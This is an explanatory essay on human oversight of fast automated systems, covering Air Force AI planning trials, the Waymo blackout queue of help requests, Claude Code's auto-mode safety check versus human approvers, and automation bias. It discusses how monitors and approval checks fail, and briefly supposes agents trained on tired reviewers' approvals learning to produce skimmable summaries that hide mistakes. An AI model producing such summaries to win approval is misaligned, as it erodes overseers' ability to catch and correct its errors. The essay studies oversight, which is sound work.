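The US Air Force has tested how much faster planning becomes when software does part of it. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. The team in charge of the Advanced Battle Management System leads the series with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the 805th Combat Training Squadron. Six companies and one military team built software for each of the two experiments in the table.

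| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan courses of action |
| Time for software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Options | 10 from software, 3 from people | More from software |
| Errors | About the same for both | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |

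The organisations that ran the DASH experiments also reported the results. The DASH 2 times and option counts come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The error comparison comes from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and the DASH 3 figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article. DefenseScoop reporters watched part of DASH 2, but the results in their article, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), also came from an official.

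The official figures differ widely. Based on Claude's times, the DASH 2 software was about 120 times as fast as people, but Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast. Ohlund also reported 30 times as many options, while Claude's counts give just over three times as many. The two officers may have been measuring different things.

If the DASH 3 error rates held in a real war, it would never be worth waiting for people to write these plans, because people were slower and wrong more often. But Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool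 had carefully reformatted all the briefing data for its software. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The comparison is also between people who write plans and software that writes them. A commander who approves a finished plan needs much less than 19 minutes, and may notice something the software missed. In DASH 2, for example, the software could pair a target with a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for cloud. Claude concluded that a person would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

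However, fast software can create a new delay if people have to check everything it produces. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the 16 minutes people took to do the job themselves. The software ranked its suggestions, so a commander could look at only the top few, but would then depend on the ranking.

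A follow-up experiment in May 2026 combined three kinds of tool. One officer said a team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one task used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). But the Air Force was still analysing the data and had only initial trends on speed.

### Do people get more done without approval steps?

Waiting also slows ordinary office work, where a coding agent may sit idle until its user notices a request. If an agent makes 40 requests in an afternoon and waits 30 seconds for each answer, it loses 20 minutes.

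Claude Code's auto mode removes most of these waits by having an automated check approve each action instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) than other users.

Auto mode may have caused some of that gain, since it lets agents work longer without interruption. But Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned people to auto mode at random. Teams that chose it may already have been more productive, or may have had more routine work and better automated tests. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were or how much work it took to fix them later. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product. A fairer test would randomly assign similar teams to each mode and compare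 the finished, working software after several months.

### The pressure to go faster

Competition can make waiting more harmful than the task itself does. A driver's time to react depends on the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle, while a trader's or military commander's depends on how fast their rivals act. If one side automates and speeds up, d rises and t* falls for the other side.

Suppose two trading firms each earn $10 million a year while both have staff check large orders. If one drops the check, it earns $14 million and the other earns $2 million. If both drop it, accidents become more common and each earns $6 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the check whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn $6 million instead of $10 million.

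Military officials openly argue for speed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary." Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, writes that if people make military AI perform worse, commanders may have to choose between removing human oversight and giving an advantage to opponents with fewer scruples. Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, thinks the solution is to build better teams of people and machines.

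Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, agrees that competition pushes armed forces to automate, but argues that this makes human judgment more important. The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orienting, which means making sense of the situation, although people often cite Boyd as an advocate of speed. If a force has misread the situation, going through the cycle faster only leads it to make mistakes sooner.

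Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly coupled systems, where one event quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to recover. This argument is more convincing than Johnson's claim that machines can't supply the judgment commanders need, which recent progress in AI makes harder to defend. Before anyone noticed, even two very capable systems could drive each other into a battle, or into a crash like the one automated traders caused in 2010.

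### Judgment without a person at every step

People can shape fast decisions without approving each one if they act before or after the fast part. They can use pauses, limits set in advance, staged release and reversible actions, but each works only under certain conditions.

A pause doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage if it applies to every competitor. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Nobody could trade during the pause, so no trader could gain by ignoring it. Armies have no exchange to impose a pause on both sides, so they would need to agree to pause and trust each other to do it.

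An organisation can set limits in advance without anyone else's cooperation. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in one of its accounts, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At that average rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in about a second, without anyone needing to understand the fault.

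Auto mode in Claude Code uses an automated check that should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside site. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Staged release means trying a change on a small scale before using it everywhere. For example, an agent that sets prices for 10,000 products could change 100 of them and wait an hour while someone looks at the sales. If the new prices are wrong, 99% of the products are unaffected. But the trial has to include the behaviour that might fail. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but didn't use it until the morning of the disaster, so the gradual installation didn't reveal the problem.

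When an action can be reversed, a person can review it after it happens. A bank could send payments at once but keep the right to recall them for an hour, so a clerk would have that hour to check them instead of a few seconds. This works only if other people accept the reversal. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but they let most of Knight Capital's mistaken trades stand.

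## What happens when many systems ask for help at once?

The waiting times so far assume that a person is free to answer. In practice, one person often looks after several machines, so a machine that asks for help may have to queue behind others. Its wait depends on how often the others ask, and especially on whether they all ask at the same time.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

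Robotics researchers estimate this number from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

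fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for nine minutes, its "neglect time", and then needs one minute of help. Each robot takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten. An ordinary car has a neglect time of almost zero, so a driver can handle only one. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for other robots and tasks.

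The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts: finding the robot that needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so the tenth robot adds more work than the second.

People also step in before they have to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they finished or got stuck. The results were too high because real users redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, or gave it only short errands when they didn't trust it with long ones. In practice, teams range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

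### Why harder surroundings reduce the number

Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in a chosen direction until it meets a tree or a rock. If the forest is larger but the trees are just as far apart, the robot's neglect time stays the same. If the trees are closer together, it stops sooner and needs help more often, and each problem may take longer to solve. The table uses invented figures for the delivery robot.

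| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear streets | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| More obstacles | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| More obstacles, and harder ones | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 |

Someone who was comfortably supervising ten robots can now supervise only three. A company that bases its staffing on clear days will therefore have too few people on bad days, unless it can quickly take robots out of service.

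### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for their answer. The staff send advice rather than take control, and the car then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

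This worked for the first few hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors the trouble came as the outage lasted into the evening. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests backed up, and cars waited for replies at intersections and in traffic lanes. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. That evening Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

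City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The 1,500 figure may count stops rather than cars, since 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

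Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overwhelmed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The dispatchers had urgent information about cars in the way but couldn't reach anyone at Waymo who could act on it.

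Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could have made delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered them may have mattered.

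Waymo added the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. It has since changed its software so it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

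Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go. If they almost always approved, the checks added delay for little benefit. But if they stopped a car from crossing in front of a fire engine once in every few hundred requests, Waymo has given up a valuable safeguard. Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include how often staff told a car not to go.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

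Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions from the software, which can accept or reject their advice.

That is about 43 cars per agent. If every car were on the road and each answer took an assumed 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require each car to drive without help for an average of about 21 minutes between requests. The true interval may be much longer.

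Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His investigation also found that half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas and that Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation.

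Much of the investigation concerns latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent. Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A quarter of a second can matter when danger appears suddenly, but it makes almost no difference to a car that has already waited two minutes for an agent. To predict what will happen in the next blackout, regulators would need to know how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes.

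A quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't.

### How the queue forms

In this hypothetical example, only the number of agents comes from Waymo. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. A blackout affects 1,000 cars, and each asks for help after every five minutes of driving. While all the cars are moving, they make 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the agents can handle.

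The queue eventually stops growing, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. If Q cars are stopped, the others make (1,000 − Q)/5 requests a minute. The queue settles when this equals the number the agents can answer:

(1,000 − Q) / 5 = 140

This gives Q = 300. At 140 answers a minute, each of the 300 cars waits about two minutes, then drives for five minutes and stops again.

If the stopped cars block streets, other cars face more confusing situations and ask for help more often, and agents may need longer to understand each scene.

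| Change to the example | Cars stopped | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| Cars ask every 3 minutes | 580 | 4.1 minutes |
| Each answer takes 60 seconds | 650 | 9.3 minutes |
| Both | 790 | 11.3 minutes |

On a normal day, the same 70 agents could easily serve a much larger fleet. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once every 30 minutes, for unrelated reasons. That averages 100 requests a minute, and most minutes would have between about 80 and 120. Sharing staff works well here because when one car needs help, most of the others don't. The blackout, however, gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time.

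Software agents can fail together too. A developer might comfortably supervise ten coding agents that each need three minutes of help an hour, but if the company's login system goes down, all ten may stop within a minute. These queues can also grow without limit when work arrives faster than people can handle it. If a bank's systems refer 200 payments a minute to staff who can review 140, 3,600 payments will be waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait about 26 minutes.

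### When to ask if the reviewers are busy

When requests queue, the cost of asking in the deferral rule also includes the delay to later requests. In the earlier bank example, the system refers a payment to the experienced clerk if its own chance of error is above 3.5%. Suppose the clerk has a backlog and each referral delays 40 later payments by five minutes, at a cost of 20 cents per payment per minute. That adds $40 to the cost of asking and raises the threshold to 7.5%.

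*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a rule of this kind for social media platforms. The paper cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. The rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it would add, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation where review capacity regularly fell from nine units to two, this rule stayed close to the benchmark. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the changes in capacity.

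Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, tested a related method on small language models that answered mathematical and medical questions. Their system also refers fewer questions to experts as the queue grows. It has to learn how reliable the model is at each confidence level, but it gets feedback only after an expert has reviewed a question it referred. It therefore makes a pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability at any confidence level with few reviewed answers, so it refers more questions at first.

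That caution was useful on the medical questions. When the larger model gave the same answer on all 20 tries, it was right only 79% of the time. A version that took such agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the avoidable losses of the best version. The experiments assumed that experts are always right, so they don't show what happens when a long queue makes them careless.

A queue can also become long before the staff reach their limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait when tasks arrive at random and one team handles them in turn:

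average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and v measures how much tasks vary in length. If tasks average 10 minutes and v is 1, the wait is 10 minutes when the team is busy 50% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 190 minutes at 95%.

The v term means AI help can lengthen a queue even if it shortens the average task. Suppose one task arrives per hour on average, and each takes a person exactly 30 minutes. The average wait is 15 minutes. With AI drafts, a person needs only 10 minutes to review each task, but 5% of the drafts contain an error that later takes four hours to repair. The average task now takes 22 minutes instead of 30, but the average wait rises to 42 minutes because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it.

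Bartolucci and Vivo also show that as the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to keep it moving should check fewer drafts and check them less thoroughly. This is rational for the workflow as a whole, but it weakens scrutiny when mistakes may be most common.

Wang and Rachev (2026) analyse that conflict in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, a longer queue raises the risk threshold above which a case should go to a person. A drop in the AI's reliability lowers that threshold if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. A blackout or a new kind of fraud can lengthen the queue and reduce reliability at the same time. A system that monitors only its queue will then ask for too little help, while monitoring only reliability may send staff more cases than they can handle.

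They also prove that no rule can succeed if safety requires people to handle more cases, on average, than they can. Suppose 10 cases arrive each minute, and the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time. People must see 80% of cases when it is unreliable and 20% otherwise, so they must handle an average of 3.2 cases a minute. A team that can handle only 3 will fall further behind over time, however the system chooses cases.

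A team that can handle 4 cases a minute will keep up in the long run but fall behind during a long emergency. While the AI is unreliable, 8 cases a minute need a person, so the backlog grows by 4 a minute. After five minutes the backlog is 20 cases, which the team can clear in ten minutes once conditions improve. After six hours it is 1,440 cases.

### Ways to deal with the queue

The table applies five remedies to the example with 1,000 cars.

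| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank requests, with a tenth marked urgent | Urgent cars wait 30 seconds and others 2.3 minutes, with 300 still stopped | Someone has to recognise what is urgent |
| Answer a whole class of cases once, removing 80% of requests | About 20 cars stopped, for 30 seconds each | A wrong answer reaches every car |
| Add 20 reserve agents | 100 cars stopped, for about 33 seconds each | The reserves have little to do on most days |
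| Have cars wait at the kerb | 300 cars still waiting, but out of traffic | There may be no free space |
| Improve the software so that cars ask half as often | About 48 cars stopped, for 30 seconds each | The next event may be one it can't handle |

Ranking requests can't reduce total waiting time, but it can keep an ambulance from being held up. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for this purpose, according to the SFCTA. The system needs to consider how each car affects others, since freeing one car may release five behind it. It also needs a separate, staffed line for emergency services, because a blocked fire crew can't wait behind hundreds of routine confirmations.

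Giving one answer for a whole class of cases, as in Waymo's outage update, makes the best use of scarce human attention. A person can spend ten minutes on one careful decision instead of 30 seconds on each of hundreds. But the cases have to be alike, and when traffic lights are out, an intersection where a police officer is directing traffic needs a different answer from an empty one. If agents handle 7,000 crossings separately and get 1% wrong, they make 70 errors, whereas one wrong shared instruction could affect all 7,000.

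The company also has to have thought of the class beforehand. Telling cars about a power cut would not have helped in two other San Francisco incidents. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

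Reserve staff are more flexible because they can deal with problems that nobody anticipated. But it would take about 91 agents to keep up with the 1,000 cars in the example, and about 273 if the same thing happened to all 3,000. A company could train other employees to help in emergencies, although they would be out of practice when needed.

A safe default reduces the harm from waiting when nobody can answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that can reach a safe state alone. For a whole fleet, the safe default may be to stop accepting passengers early, while there are still clear streets and parking spaces, as Koopman recommended.

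More capable software would prevent many requests, provided the cars can handle the situations they stop asking about. As with the closed freeway lanes, a car can go wrong without any sign that it asked for help. A company that receives fewer requests may also be tempted to employ fewer agents. If the cars asked half as often on normal days and Waymo halved its staff to 35, each agent would be as busy as before. But if an unfamiliar event then made 1,000 cars ask every five minutes, 650 of them would be stopped at any moment, and each request would take more than nine minutes.

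## Do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

A shorter queue helps only if the person handling it notices when something is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why noticing errors gets harder as machines get better. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge wrote that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Someone who watches software run a plant has to step in only when something has gone wrong. The job then needs more skill than usual, but this person is less practiced and knows less about the plant's current state than someone who runs it by hand all day.

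### How people miss mistakes

A supervisor can miss a mistake for several separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The best-known problem is fading attention. Citing experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms therefore have to monitor the readings, and somebody still has to notice if an alarm stops working.

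Even alert people find rare errors hard to catch. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI agent's requests is dangerous, and a developer answers 100 a day. A dangerous request then arrives about once every two working weeks. Almost every time the developer looks closely, the request turns out to be harmless, so they learn to look less closely.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a shadow on an X-ray because the software marked the image as clear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this and related habits. People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that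 code is correct if it passes its tests.

A supervisor may also lack situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Automation can also make the situation harder to understand by hiding a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may keep refilling it, so the level will look normal until the leak outpaces the pump.

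Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. Keeping the person busy doesn't fix it, because they already have plenty to do.

Skills take longer to fade. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never get that experience.

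Even an alert and skilled supervisor can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does it faster. The supervisor can judge only whether a decision seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" when the computer was used because human judgment wasn't good enough. But checking is sometimes much easier than doing. For example, a person who couldn't design a bridge can still see that a design is too short to reach the other bank.

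### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review Claude Code's actions. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

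Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table shows how the two overlapped. Anthropic published the totals for the testers and the check, along with the number of commands that only the testers stopped and the number that only the check blocked. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

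| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People were also a poor backup for the check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, instead of 89.0% with the check alone.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same.

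Records from ordinary use suggest that the type of decision matters. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Approving a plan is a single decision about a whole piece of work, and users usually have their own idea of what they want from it. A command may mean little to them, and the request to approve it interrupts whatever they were doing.

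These two rates don't measure how many mistakes people catch. A user may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind. Most permission requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The planted command is better evidence of inattention because approving it was always wrong.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A rule that requires approval for every action may therefore lead to less human review than one that requires it occasionally.

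### How far the result applies

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a wrong approval did them no harm. People who could lose their own work might pay more attention. But the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The study also tested only one kind of error, clearly dangerous commands, which should be easier to spot than subtle mistakes such as a sensible-looking calculation that uses last year's prices. People might do even worse on subtle mistakes, but so might the automated check. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, which could explain part of the decline during sessions.

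Anthropic was evaluating its own product, as it was with its productivity figures. It also compared the check with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

That post also reports a worse result for an earlier version of the check, which let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. People have an advantage on this kind of mistake if they read the approval request, because a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some files knows which files they meant.

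Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment only weakly, because an AI model graded the sessions and people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

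The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. But Willison noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially its claim to resist malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

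The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that only very large flaws in the study could reverse it, at least for obvious dangers in a long series of routine requests.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Some human-factors researchers think that the more work a machine takes over, the worse people do when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which several of them wrote. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked. But it also tended to reduce people's situation awareness, and they did worse when the machine failed.

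The pattern was strongest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. This agrees with the experiments on stages of automation that the National Academies committee summarised, but only two of the studies that covered this shift also measured how people performed after a breakdown. Most of the 18 studies used students, who may not respond to a failure as a trained crew would.

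In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the operators handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. They had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so small experiments are a poor guide to them.

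Wickens and colleagues replied that the study didn't test the effect properly, for several reasons:

- The failure was in a valve at the plant, while the software that helped the operators kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference.
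- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

The first point matters most for human oversight, because someone who oversees an AI system has to notice when the software itself is wrong. Reliable software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the nuclear study offers little reassurance that people would notice the software's own mistakes. The meta-analysis does not show how large the effect is among experts, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for complex workplaces.

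### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, is one measure of the doctor's thoroughness. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors used to this help perform without it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

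The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random. The patients who had unassisted examinations after the change may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else may have changed over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop (Science Media Centre España, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

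Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for the software to point one out. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to a possible negative effect on doctors' "behaviour". The difference matters because a reminder might correct a habit, but doctors would need practice to regain a lost skill.

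Other research suggests that doctors can learn from working with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes AI assistance as a possible source of lasting learning. A tool that points out what a doctor has missed can teach them to look for it. Whether a person learns from a tool or comes to depend on it may vary with their experience and how they use it.

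### Do AI agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing today's AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

An agent's user has to do their own job while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice in the skills needed to judge it, and so becomes a worse supervisor just as the agent takes on harder work.

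Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. An agent trained on these approvals may learn to produce more such summaries, which would make its mistakes even harder to notice.

The argument combines short-term and long-term effects. Someone whose attention fades after 50 requests may recover by the next morning, but someone who hasn't written code for three years may not. The Anthropic study is good evidence for the short-term effect, and the colonoscopy study is weak evidence for the long-term one. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

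Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that users may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a fast-moving plan. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, because an explanation can be wrong or can make a wrong answer more convincing. A better screen also won't help someone whose shift is too long.

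A third objection is that people won't need to supervise AI systems once developers have made them reliably follow human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this is possible, and that training on the approvals of tired people is unlikely to achieve it. The Anthropic study suggests a more immediate objection, that software may already do some of this checking better than people. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment.

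Their other remedies fall into six groups. The table gives an example and a likely drawback for each.

| Group | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own answer before they see the agent's | It takes time, and users may dislike it |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | An early mistake may already have spread |
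| Monitoring reviewers | The employer tracks whether reviews get shorter as the work gets more complex | It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to game the measure |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | They get less done in the meantime |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | The employer needs more staff |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | Few independent people may know the work well enough |

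Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies together. Earlier research supports some of them, while others are new proposals. The researchers expect remedies such as breaks and separate roles to be especially robust, because they don't depend on tired people noticing their own tiredness.

### A reviewer who refused

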